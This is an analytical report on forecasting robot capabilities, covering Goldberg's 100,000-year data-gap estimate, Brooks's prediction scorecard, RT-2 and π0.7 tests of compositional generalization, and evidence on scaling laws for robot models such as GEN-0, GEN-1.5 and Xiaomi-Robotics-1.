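Goldberg (2025) quantified Zaremba's complaint about data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or watch everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of was about one year long. Teams of people operating many robots had collected it in less than a year, so at that rate, matching the vision-language data would take about 100,000 years.

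The language side of the estimate can be roughly checked by assuming that a token is about three-quarters of a word. A person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would then take about 88,000 years to read the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V3-Base.

The robot side of the estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold. Companies will not keep collecting data at the same rate. If they collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Robot models can also learn from sources other than robots. π0.5 could do chores in unfamiliar homes after training on less than 17 days of recordings from mobile robots, along with data from other robots and the web. The estimate illustrates well how scarce the data is, but it is a poor forecast of when capable robots will arrive.

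Goldberg also considers two cheaper sources of data. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but he calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and friction depends on tiny variations in a surface that are hard to measure. The other source, YouTube, has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands. However, software can't yet recover precise finger movements from a flat image, and video doesn't record force.

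His own proposal is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, combined learned models with conventional engineering to build machines that sort packages. The machines gathered 22 years of data in four years. They drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out. A warehouse can accept that, but customers would be much less tolerant of a home robot that dropped things that often, so the method gives builders the most data where mistakes do little harm. Package sorting also varies much less than housework, and it is unclear how much of the data would help a robot wash dishes.

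Researchers disagree about whether more data would be enough. Goldberg accepts that models trained on data will eventually beat hand-built engineering, but doubts it will happen soon. Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, because their training largely ignores the forces and inertia a robot's body must manage. If he is right, even 100,000 years of the same recordings would not produce a dexterous hand. Astra's score on RoboDojo also raises the possibility that a model can learn part of the job from text and images.

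### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year, a few "by" a given year, and some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (August 2026), Brooks scored seven of his predictions early because he thought the results were already clear. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. He still expects to be right, even though he now counts services with remote helpers, which he had originally ruled out. He also had no doubt that by 2028 no robot would be helping elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed.

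He has made mistakes in both directions:

- **Taxis.** He predicted that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked in a major city before 2032. By January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early.
- **Conversation.** He expected products by 2025 that could hold a conversation with long-term context. He now says this was too optimistic, because language models still lacked a suitable memory.
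- **Delivery.** He thought a laboratory might show a robot carrying a package from a van into a house as early as 2025. He has still seen no plausible demonstration.
- **Electric cars.** He said they would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. The share was under 8.5% in 2025, so the prediction was correct, but he calls it far too optimistic.

In January 2026, he also wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic use of a taxi without a steering wheel. By mid-November, the Los Angeles Times had reported that Tesla had launched its Cybercab in Austin and that federal regulators had opened an investigation a day later. He may have been wrong about this too, depending on how closely people supervise the cars.

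Brooks's record is better than that of the executives he criticises, but his format makes success easier. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. He also classes the San Francisco taxis as "hemming and hawing", his category for achievements that look like what he predicted but rely on hidden human help, rather than as a plain miss. This is fair, since the original promise was a car that needed no help. But passengers may not care about that help, and his prediction would have badly misled a forecaster who wanted to know when a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat would open.

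### Honest mistakes and publicity

Missing a target surprises the people who announced it only if they believed they would meet it. A company that needs investors has good reason to announce an early date, so a public target alone is weak evidence of what its engineers expected.

Tesla's target of 500 taxis in Austin looks more like publicity. With less than three months of the year left, the company must have known how many cars it had ready. Within weeks, the goal fell to about 60. Tesla also set its target for six other cities when, according to Brooks, it apparently could not get permits there even for taxis with a safety monitor. Neither target depended on an unsolved scientific question that an honest forecaster might have misjudged.

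OpenAI's robot hand is better evidence of a real mistake. The company spent years on the approach and then closed the team. The person who closed it admitted that they had expected the approach to go much further, and he had little to gain from saying so. But he said this afterwards, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a dated forecast for the hand.

The 18 failed forecasts about cars are harder to judge. All of them were too optimistic, which could mean that companies were exaggerating or that their engineers all underestimated how hard driving was. Internal records, particularly logs of how often a human had to step in, would help to distinguish between these explanations. Cruise, a taxi company owned by General Motors, later admitted that people had been intervening a few percent of the time in cars that the public thought were driverless. Its staff must have known that the cars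 were less capable than they looked.

Publicity can't fully explain the missed forecasts, because Brooks had no driverless car or care robot to sell and was still too optimistic about home robots, deliveries and care for the elderly. Waymo's recent targets suggest that companies can forecast well when they promise only to expand to the next few cities, using cars and methods they already have. But those targets don't show when a car will manage without remote help or when a robot will be able to do housework.

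## RT-2 and π0.7: robot models that combined skills not taught together

Robot data is scarce, but that matters less if a robot doesn't need recordings of every job it does. Suppose a robot has to apply 20 movements, such as picking up and pushing, to 500 kinds of object. If it needs demonstrations of every pair, people have to record 10,000 combinations. If it can learn the movements and objects separately and then combine them, 520 sets of examples might be enough. Researchers call this ability to combine familiar parts in new ways compositional generalization. Google's RT-2 showed a limited form of it in 2023, and Physical Intelligence claimed a broader form for its model π0.7 in 2026.

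### Movements as tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model". The researchers started with vision-language models that Google had already trained on images and text from the web: PaLI-X in two sizes, with 5 billion and 55 billion parameters, and a 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E. These models could only output text tokens, so the researchers wrote the robot's movements as text.

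Each movement is a list of eight whole numbers. One sets whether the attempt ends. Three give the distance to shift the gripper along each axis, three give the angles to rotate it, and one sets how far it opens. Apart from the end signal, each number stands for one of 256 equal steps across the possible range. If the gripper could shift by up to 10 centimetres either way (an invented figure), each step would be about 0.8 millimetres. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the researchers reassigned its 256 rarest tokens to represent the steps.

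The robot data came from 13 robots that Google operated over 17 months in an office kitchen. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, people steered them through tasks more than 130,000 times. The recordings covered only seven skills, such as picking up an object, knocking one over or opening a drawer. During training, the model received a camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to do the task. It learned to predict the numbers representing that action the same way it had learned to predict words. The researchers kept the original web data as between a third and a half of the training examples so that the model would not forget it.

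RT-2 controlled a robot one movement at a time, receiving a new image after each. The models were too large for the robots' own computers, so Google ran them in a data centre and sent the commands over a network. The largest model produced one to three movements a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version about five. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the ideal at about 50 and describes a robot that grabbed a strawberry and lurched back and forth for several seconds before barely getting it into the right bowl.

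### What RT-2 learned from the web

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. They mainly compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier Google model with 35 million parameters that learned from the same robot recordings but did not start from a vision-language model.

| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training data | 92% | 93% | 91% |
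| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Symbols, such as "move apple to tree" | 16% | 36% | 82% |
| Reasoning, such as "pick a healthy drink" | 16% | 43% | 46% |
| Recognising people in photographs | 20% | 43% | 53% |

RT-2 did much better when the instruction or the scene required knowledge missing from its robot data, but it was no better at the tasks that data covered.

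RT-1 is much smaller than RT-2, so size might explain part of the gap. To check, the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on the robot recordings from random starting weights. It succeeded in only 9% of the trials with unfamiliar objects and scenes, compared with 42% when the same model started from the pretrained weights. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because a model that large needs more data than the recordings provided. But RT-1, which was small enough to learn from them, still succeeded in only 32% of the trials.

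The test scenes may not have been entirely "unfamiliar" to the PaLM-E version. Brohan and colleagues mention in a footnote that PaLM-E's earlier training included robot images that could resemble those scenes, though without any movements attached. They give no such warning about the PaLI-X version, which had the same average.

The web data taught RT-2 no new movements. The model could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, but it did poorly at using tools, grasping objects by the handle, and folding towels or wiping with them. Another version was trained to push blocks around a table, and its robot data for that table included nothing that behaved like a pen. When the researchers asked it to push a pen, it moved to the pen, but the pen rolled off the table.

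*Speaking robot*, Google's announcement, made the larger claim that RT-2 had an idea of how to throw away trash even though nobody had trained it to take that action. However, the model learned from the web data which objects were trash, and all the movements could have come from the robot recordings, which included picking objects up and placing them in containers.

### What the RT-2 team expected

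In the best-known RT-2 test, the researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg. They told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data, and it did. Nearly three years later, Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told Understanding AI that this was when it "clicked for us that it could actually work". He also called the demonstration "totally unimpressive" as an example of what robots could do.

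The measured result is less striking than the anecdote. The researchers ran each of the three celebrity instructions five times. The larger RT-2 succeeded in 8 of the 15 trials (53%), and RT-1 succeeded in 3. A robot that always took the can to a photograph but chose the photograph at random would succeed in about 5. With so few trials, the difference between the models could be luck. The full set of tests on symbols, reasoning and people is much stronger evidence because it covers 38 instructions and 190 trials per model. RT-2 averaged 60% across the three categories, and RT-1 averaged 17%.

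Hausman's recollection suggests that the team was unsure whether the method would work, but not that they thought it unlikely to. They built RT-2 to bring web knowledge into robot control, and Google DeepMind (2023) explained that they first searched for tasks that needed both web knowledge and robot experience, then defined the three categories. So the team was looking for this ability, whereas OpenAI was not looking for GPT-3's ability to make websites. The search may also have favoured the kinds of task on which RT-2 had already done well.

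Brohan and colleagues wrote that they expected objects, relations and other concepts to transfer from the web, but not new motions, and the results matched. They published this expectation only alongside the results, as with GPT-3's in-context learning, but it gives no reason to call RT-2 a surprise. At most, an ambitious plan worked better than its builders had assumed.

### How π0.7 learns from good and bad attempts

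Hausman and four other members of the RT-2 team left Google and founded Physical Intelligence with two people from outside. Their model π0.7, released in April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters. It combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3, with an action expert of 860 million parameters, like the one in π0.5. It has a short memory because it can receive up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart.

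The main change was in the training data. Robot developers usually select good demonstrations and discard the rest. Physical Intelligence had many slow or failed attempts by people, along with recordings of its earlier models at work. Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained on all of this without any distinction would average the good and bad strategies together. They therefore told the model more about each recording:

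- a description of the current step in words, such as "open the fridge door"
- the length of the attempt, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment
- subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step
- whether the commands set the robot's joint angles or the position of its gripper

Training randomly left out most of these items in some examples, so the model learned to work without them. When the robot does a task, operators always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. They also ask for a speed that only about 15% of the recorded attempts at that task matched. The model can learn from a clumsy attempt without imitating it later, because the attempt's labels differ from the ones operators request.

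During training, the subgoal images are real frames from later in each recording. A new task has no recording, so a second model, with 14 billion parameters, generates the images while the robot works. It generates new ones every four seconds, or sooner if the instruction changes. Physical Intelligence built this model from BAGEL, an image generator already trained on web data, so knowledge from the web can also influence the robot's behaviour through the images. A picture of an open fridge with the gripper on its handle shows details that the words "open the fridge door" leave out.

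π0.7 matched the company's specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, although Physical Intelligence had tuned each of those models for a single job with reinforcement learning. These jobs were in π0.7's training data. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar arm

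Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding shirts with a small two-armed robot, but it had no recordings of any laundry folding on another of its robots, a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The UR5e arms are longer, much heavier, and hard for people to steer precisely. π0.7 folded T-shirts with them in 80% of its attempts.

For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced robot operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms either. Each made three attempts without warming up, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time. Thirty attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The test compares how well people and the model transfer a skill to unfamiliar arms, and the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

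The model also changed its technique. On the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 approached from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. This suggests it was not simply replaying the recorded movements. But its training included the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a bag into a backpack, and it may have learned from those how these arms usually grasp things. Even then, it would have combined folding learned from one robot with grasping learned from another, which is the kind of combination Physical Intelligence was claiming.

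In a post about π0.7, Ai and colleagues wrote that "to our surprise" it could fold laundry consistently on the UR5e. They also tested transfer in the other direction, from the UR5e to the small robot. π0.5 did very badly at putting a bag into a backpack and stacking plastic containers, while the next model, π0.6, did quite well. Anyone who had run those tests when π0.6 was new would have had a reason to expect more transfer from π0.7. Ai and colleagues present the three models' results together, so it is not clear whether anyone had seen the trend beforehand.

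### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence's most discussed test was to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had recorded no demonstrations. Given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", π0.7 completed only part of the job after a few false starts.

The researchers then had a person coach the robot one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer" or "pick up the sweet potato", and it did much better. They repeated this several times and used the instructions to train a high-level policy, a model that chooses the next instruction based on the scene, in place of the person. With this policy and no new recordings of movements, the robot could load the air fryer by itself about as well as it had with live coaching.

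Coaching gives the robot the order of the steps, which is much of what makes an unfamiliar appliance hard to use. The robot still has to find the handle and pull it the right way, so it does more than follow instructions. But the result does not show that π0.7 could work out how to use an air fryer without coaching. Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, acknowledged this limit in an article carried by BusinessGhana, saying nobody could simply tell the model to go and make some toast.

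The model's success depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told the same outlet that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, it succeeded 95% of the time. As with language models before chain-of-thought prompting, a forecaster who saw only the early experiment would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task.

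The researchers then searched at length for the source of this ability. They found two episodes of their own in which a robot in a home closed an air fryer, and some recordings in DROID, an open collection of robot data. They described these as quite different from what π0.7 had done. BusinessGhana instead reports only two relevant episodes in the whole dataset, one of them from an open-source collection.

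The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examined the DROID clip in the company's video. In the clip, a Franka robot arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues scored the task in four parts, and each part has a plausible source in the training data.

| Part of the task | Closest known example |
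|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | The Franka arm opens an air-fryer drawer |
| Pick up the sweet potato | Robots pick up many other objects |
| Put it inside | The Franka arm puts a bottle in the drawer |
| Close the air fryer | A robot in a home pushes the basket in |

π0.7 did more than copy the DROID clip, because it had to carry out the movements on a different robot with another kind of arm, and with different food in a different kitchen. But the clip had already combined the two parts that seem most particular to an air fryer, opening the drawer and putting something in it. The test is therefore weaker evidence of recombination than it would be if those parts had come from unrelated tasks.

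Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is so large that they cannot say for certain which tasks are new, since a related skill may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because compositional generalization means remixing familiar skills, and a user only cares whether the robot does the job.

That answer is good enough for someone who wants a robot to use an air fryer, but a forecaster also needs to know whether π0.7 depends on close matches in its training data. If it does, its abilities will grow roughly as fast as companies record new tasks. If it can combine parts of very different tasks, its abilities could grow much faster, and a list of the recorded tasks would be a poor guide to what it can do.

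### The researchers' surprise

Ashwin Balakrishna, a research scientist at Physical Intelligence, told BusinessGhana that he can usually guess what a model will do because he knows what is in its data. In the months before π0.7's release, he said, he was "genuinely surprised" for the first time. He had bought a set of toy gears at random and asked the robot to rotate one, and the robot did. Levine compared the results to the moment researchers saw GPT-2 write a story about unicorns in the Andes. He also said progress had been faster than he expected a couple of years earlier.

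These statements are weak evidence, because none of the researchers appears to have recorded a prediction. Physical Intelligence also had a financial interest in sounding surprised, since a model that surprises its builders is more attractive to investors than one that works as planned. BusinessGhana reported that the company was discussing an investment that would value it at $11 billion, nearly double its previous valuation.

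Balakrishna's account is still more useful than most, because he explained how he makes his guesses and named a task he guessed wrong about. But people tend to remember the random purchase that worked and forget the ones that didn't. The gear story can't show how often the model would succeed with objects from the same shop. Ai and colleagues tested the model more systematically on turning a gear set and on a few other short jobs, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press. They found that it could do these without coaching, though they chose the jobs themselves.

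The comment most relevant to forecasting came from Shi, who said it was very hard to tell where the model's knowledge came from, or where it would succeed or fail. If she is right, even people with full access to the training data cannot reliably predict the model's abilities, and outsiders have far less information.

### How to test whether a task is new

The air-fryer task involved a new pairing of robot and appliance but probably no new type of movement, so someone could reasonably call it either new or familiar. For a test to be fair, the testers should state what is supposed to be new before they see the result.

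They should also search the training data before the test. Physical Intelligence searched after the robot had succeeded, when the company already had an interesting result to explain. The search has to cover what happens in the recordings, not just labels such as "air fryer", because a robot sliding a tray into an oven may have learned much of the same skill. Even then, it would miss the data other companies used to train Gemma 3 and BAGEL.

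The most convincing check is to remove the closest examples, retrain the model and repeat the test. If π0.7 could still load the air fryer after training without the DROID clip and the two closing episodes, the case for recombination would be much stronger. Retraining is expensive but possible. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the most varied 20% of their data and another without a random 20%. Removing the varied data hurt performance on new tasks more, which supports the idea that the model draws on many different jobs, but this result does not show whether any particular success depended on a close match.

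Testers can also choose tasks that contradict the training data. In π0.7's recordings, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. Ai and colleagues told the robot to do the opposite, so a model that ignored the instruction and repeated its usual behaviour would fail. The company's earlier models mostly failed, and π0.7 did much better. In another test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the company had collected data only for moving food the other way. π0.7 needed the subgoal images to succeed at this. These are better tests of novelty than the air fryer, though all the individual movements may have been familiar. The researchers also kept the robot's attempts at such tests out of the training data, so the model could not have learned from them.

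Testers should also settle the wording in advance or report every version they tried. Otherwise, a 95% success rate may depend on half an hour of human problem-solving on a task that is supposed to be new to the robot. They should also report every task they attempted, including those the robot failed.

Outsiders can now do some of this. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers run its latest models on their own robots. An independent laboratory could pick tasks that the company has never seen and keep them secret until the day of the test. But the laboratory could not search the company's data, so Physical Intelligence would have to find the recordings closest to those tasks and publish them.

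To find out whether the results surprise anyone, the researchers would have to write down a probability for each task before the robot tries it. Suppose Balakrishna gave each of 20 new tasks a 10% chance and the robot did 12 of them. He would have expected about two successes, so anyone could see how surprised he was. If he had given each task a 60% chance, 12 successes would be what he expected.

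## Whether robot models follow scaling laws

Since 2024, researchers have found that robot models, like language models, improve along fairly regular curves as developers add data. Developers have begun to train these robot models on hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded movement. However, many of the curves predict how closely a model will match recorded movements, which does not reliably indicate whether the robot will complete its task.

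### Variety and repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) examines how a robot's performance in new places depends on its training data. Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. Most of the work was on two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded the demonstrations with a handheld gripper rather than a robot.

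The researchers varied the number of objects (such as different bottles) and environments, up to 32 of either, and the number of demonstrations for each, up to 120. They then tested each policy on objects or in environments that were not in its training data. Testers awarded up to 3 points for each step of the task, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect score was 1.

The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

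1 − S = β × X^α

- S is the score.
- X is the number of objects, of environments, or of environments that each have their own object.
- β and α are fitted constants. α is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as X grows.

With training data from 32 environments, each with its own mouse, the robot scored 0.933 at placing the mouse. The formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, so cutting the gap to a perfect score to about a seventh would take about 37 times as many environments. Lin and colleagues did not test this prediction. Each curve is fitted to only six points, and the formula assumes that enough variety would eventually make the robot perfect. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they had too little data to estimate where the curve would flatten.

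Variety in the demonstrations mattered far more than the number collected in each environment. Extra demonstrations in the same environments helped at first and then made almost no difference. With 32 environments, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per environment.

The researchers then used this finding to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people spent an afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. In eight new environments, the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers. This is better evidence than the fitted curves, because the researchers chose the amount of data before they saw the results.

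Each policy learned only one task, though. Lin and colleagues did not study how performance changes with the number of tasks, which they thought would require data from thousands of tasks. Their law can help a developer who wants a robot to fold towels in more homes, but it can't predict when a robot will be able to do a job nobody has demonstrated.

### More hours of data

Handheld and wearable devices also made much larger datasets possible. In November 2025, the startup Generalist announced GEN-0, a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects. That is about 31 years of continuous recording, compared with one year in the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of.

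Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes how the company pretrained models on different amounts of this data and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining reduced the error in predicting the next action on all 16. The company fitted the formula

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the prediction error on a set of tasks, D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. This has the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' law for language models. Generalist says it can use the formula to estimate how well a model would predict movements for handling clothes after pretraining on a billion recordings.

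Success on real robots also rose with the amount of pretraining data, in comparisons where the testers did not know which model they were judging. The gain was significant even when the models had only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. In this case, then, success rose as prediction error fell. But the formula predicts only the error, not the success rate, which a customer would need to know.

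The electronics company Xiaomi measured success more directly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, but the scaling tests used only about 20,000 of those hours because computing power was limited. Xiaomi trained a 5-billion-parameter model on different fractions of the 20,000 hours, gave each version the same further training on robot data, and tested it on four tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa. The model had been trained on these tasks, but the rooms and the particular objects were new to it.

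| Share of the 20,000 hours used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 12.5% | 53% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 100% | 75% |

Here too, the prediction error fell and the success rate rose as the data increased. The last doubling of the data added 6 percentage points to the success rate. If every further doubling did the same, the full 100,000 hours would bring it to about 89%. This forecast is very rough, because Xiaomi did not fit a formula to these results and the gains have to shrink as the rate approaches 100%.

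The most impressive success rates came from GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026 after expanding its dataset to half a million hours. The company published full comparisons for three tasks, and each of GEN-1's results used about one hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
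| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist roughly doubled the data between the two models, but it also improved its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from scale, so these numbers shouldn't be read as a scaling curve. Generalist says some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%, so these three are probably among the best.

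### Larger models

Generalist also reported a threshold in model size for GEN-0. Its 1-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from more data early in training, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion continued to improve. Generalist calls this failure "ossification" and describes the difference as a surprising phase transition. Other researchers had seen ossification in language models, but only in ones with about 10 million parameters. The company suggests that models learning physical skills may need to be much larger before they benefit from large amounts of data, and it connects this to Moravec's paradox.

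The gap between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters is wide enough to hide a gradual change, as the gap between GPT-3's two largest sizes was. The threshold also appeared in prediction error on a single task that the company kept out of training, so it may not apply to success on a real robot.

Xiaomi's results neither confirm nor contradict this, because even the smallest model it compared had more than twice as many parameters as the ones that ossified, and was trained on less than a tenth as much data as GEN-0. Xiaomi trained models with 2.6 billion, 5.1 billion and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours of data, and they succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of the real-robot trials. Prediction error varied less across these models than across the ones trained on different amounts of data, so *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* concludes that data was the main bottleneck.

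In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, with up to 552 billion parameters. They left the weights of existing vision-language models unchanged and attached a new network, trained on robot demonstrations, that turned each model's internal representation of the scene into movements. The network's design and the demonstrations were the same for every model. The table gives success rates on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO consists of tabletop tasks, LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings in those tasks, and RoboCasa is set in unfamiliar kitchens.

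| Vision-language model | Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% |

Scores on LIBERO rose fairly steadily with model size. But on RoboCasa, going from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters made almost no difference, and on LIBERO-PRO the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one. A forecaster with only those results would have expected very little from a larger model and been surprised by the 552-billion-parameter one.

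But that model differs from the others in more than size. It comes from another developer, activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and received 568 tokens per observation on RoboCasa, while the others received 212. Any of these differences could have contributed to the jump, and so could luck in training, since Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once. They also did not fit a scaling law.

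They also claim that the largest model needs fewer demonstrations. On one group of LIBERO tasks, with five demonstrations per task and 5,000 training updates, it succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a 2-billion-parameter model. But after 20,000 updates, the smaller model reached 67.4% while the larger one stayed at about 77%, so most of the original gap was due to the smaller model learning more slowly.

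### Why a lower error may not help the robot

Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The policies built on the 2-billion and 552-billion-parameter models had almost the same prediction error on recordings kept out of training, 0.0095 and 0.0094. The smaller model plugged in the charger in 4 of 10 attempts and the larger one in 9 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap this wide would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but far from certain. The gap narrowed when the researchers moved the charger or the power strip beyond most of the training positions, with the smaller model succeeding in 5 of 15 attempts and the larger one in 8 of 15.

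Lin and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the part of the policy that processes images, and the policy with the lower error did clearly worse on the real robot. It had an average squared error of 0.0049 and scored 0.72, while the other had an error of 0.006 and scored 0.90. In another experiment, error and score correlated almost perfectly. They found no pattern in the exceptions, so they used the error mainly to catch policies with obvious problems.

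The two measures can diverge because a real robot's mistakes move it away from the recorded positions. The prediction error doesn't measure this, since researchers start each prediction from the recording, however bad the last one was.

A robot policy's ability to recover from slips can matter more than how rarely it slips. Suppose a task takes 1,000 movements and a policy has a 0.1% chance at each one of a slip it can't recover from. It will finish about 37% of the time. A second policy that slips twice as often but recovers from nine slips in ten will finish about 82% of the time. The second policy could still easily have the higher prediction error, because that error is measured on recordings of skilled people, which include few slips and so hardly test recovery.

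The error is also an average over the whole task, with every moment weighted equally. Being off by a few millimetres makes no difference while an arm is reaching across a table, but it can keep a plug from entering a socket. In the charger test, every failure from the usual starting position happened during insertion.

Some tasks also have several good solutions. If a person picked up a cup by the handle, a model that would have held it by the rim gets a high error, even though that grasp is also sensible. Generalist reports that some models with high prediction errors retain a wider range of possible actions, which can make them better starting points for reinforcement learning.

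Even when lower prediction error goes with higher task success, results from different robots are hard to combine into one curve. Researchers can compare language models by their loss on the same text, but one robot model may predict joint angles for one body while another predicts gripper positions for a different one, so their errors measure different things. Letian Fu writes in a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, that robot data is tied to specific hardware and environments, and that robots do not yet benefit from scaling as language models do.

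Success rates are a poor common measure because they depend on the difficulty of the task and the test conditions. Lin and colleagues declined to compare scores even between rounds of their own tests, because the rooms and starting positions had changed. Hours of data are no better, since a robot would probably learn much less from a thousand hours in one kitchen than from a thousand hours spread over a thousand kitchens.

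*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) combined results from 327 papers and found a pattern consistent with earlier scaling laws. An average over so many robots and tasks is good evidence that more data and computing power tend to help, but it can't be used to predict when a specific robot will be able to pack a particular box in a warehouse.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

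In-context learning is the strongest candidate for a robot ability that appears with scale. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot could attempt a new task after a single demonstration, with no change to the model's weights. An operator inserts a 3- to 12-second demonstration, recorded with handheld grippers or by the robot itself, into the model's 30-second memory, and the model then controls the robot.

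The average success rate was 59% across 10 short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. When the company instead trained the model on five minutes of demonstrations per task, with only 10 updates to its weights, the rate rose to 83%. GEN-1.5 could also chain two demonstrations, unzipping a pouch and then taking money out of it, although neither demonstration showed the movements in between.

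Generalist says it did not train the model to learn this way and did not expect the result. The pretraining data contained only continuous stretches of activity, never a demonstration followed by a separate attempt. The company suggests that because physical work is repetitive, the model may have learned to detect a pattern and continue it.

The company had some warning, however. As pretraining went on, it found that the model could learn a new task with hundreds of updates, then tens, then one. Trying it with none was the obvious next step, and the company concedes in its announcement that the result is "perhaps obvious in hindsight". As with GPT-3's ability to write Python, a company is claiming surprise about its own product after the event.

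It is also unclear how much scale contributed to GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one demonstration. To show that an ability appears with scale, a developer needs to give smaller models the same test. The announcement includes no one-demonstration scores for GEN-0, GEN-1 or a smaller GEN-1.5. The company also changed the architecture and training methods several times during the eight months of pretraining.

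In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) argues that in-context learning does not seem to arise naturally in robots, unlike in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. He also describes earlier research by a team led by Edward Johns, which taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day with one demonstration of each. The team broke tasks into simpler parts, so one-demonstration learning doesn't always depend on a huge dataset, although GEN-1.5 may be unusual in having acquired it without special training.

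Skild AI, another startup, took the approach that Paxton describes. It says it built its model S1 "from the ground up as an in-context learner", which a person prompts with a video of the task. The company was aiming for this ability, so it was not surprising in itself that S1 had it. Skild AI's chief executive told The Robot Report that S1 can follow a video of a person doing a long and complex task. The longest tasks last ten minutes, according to DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1*.

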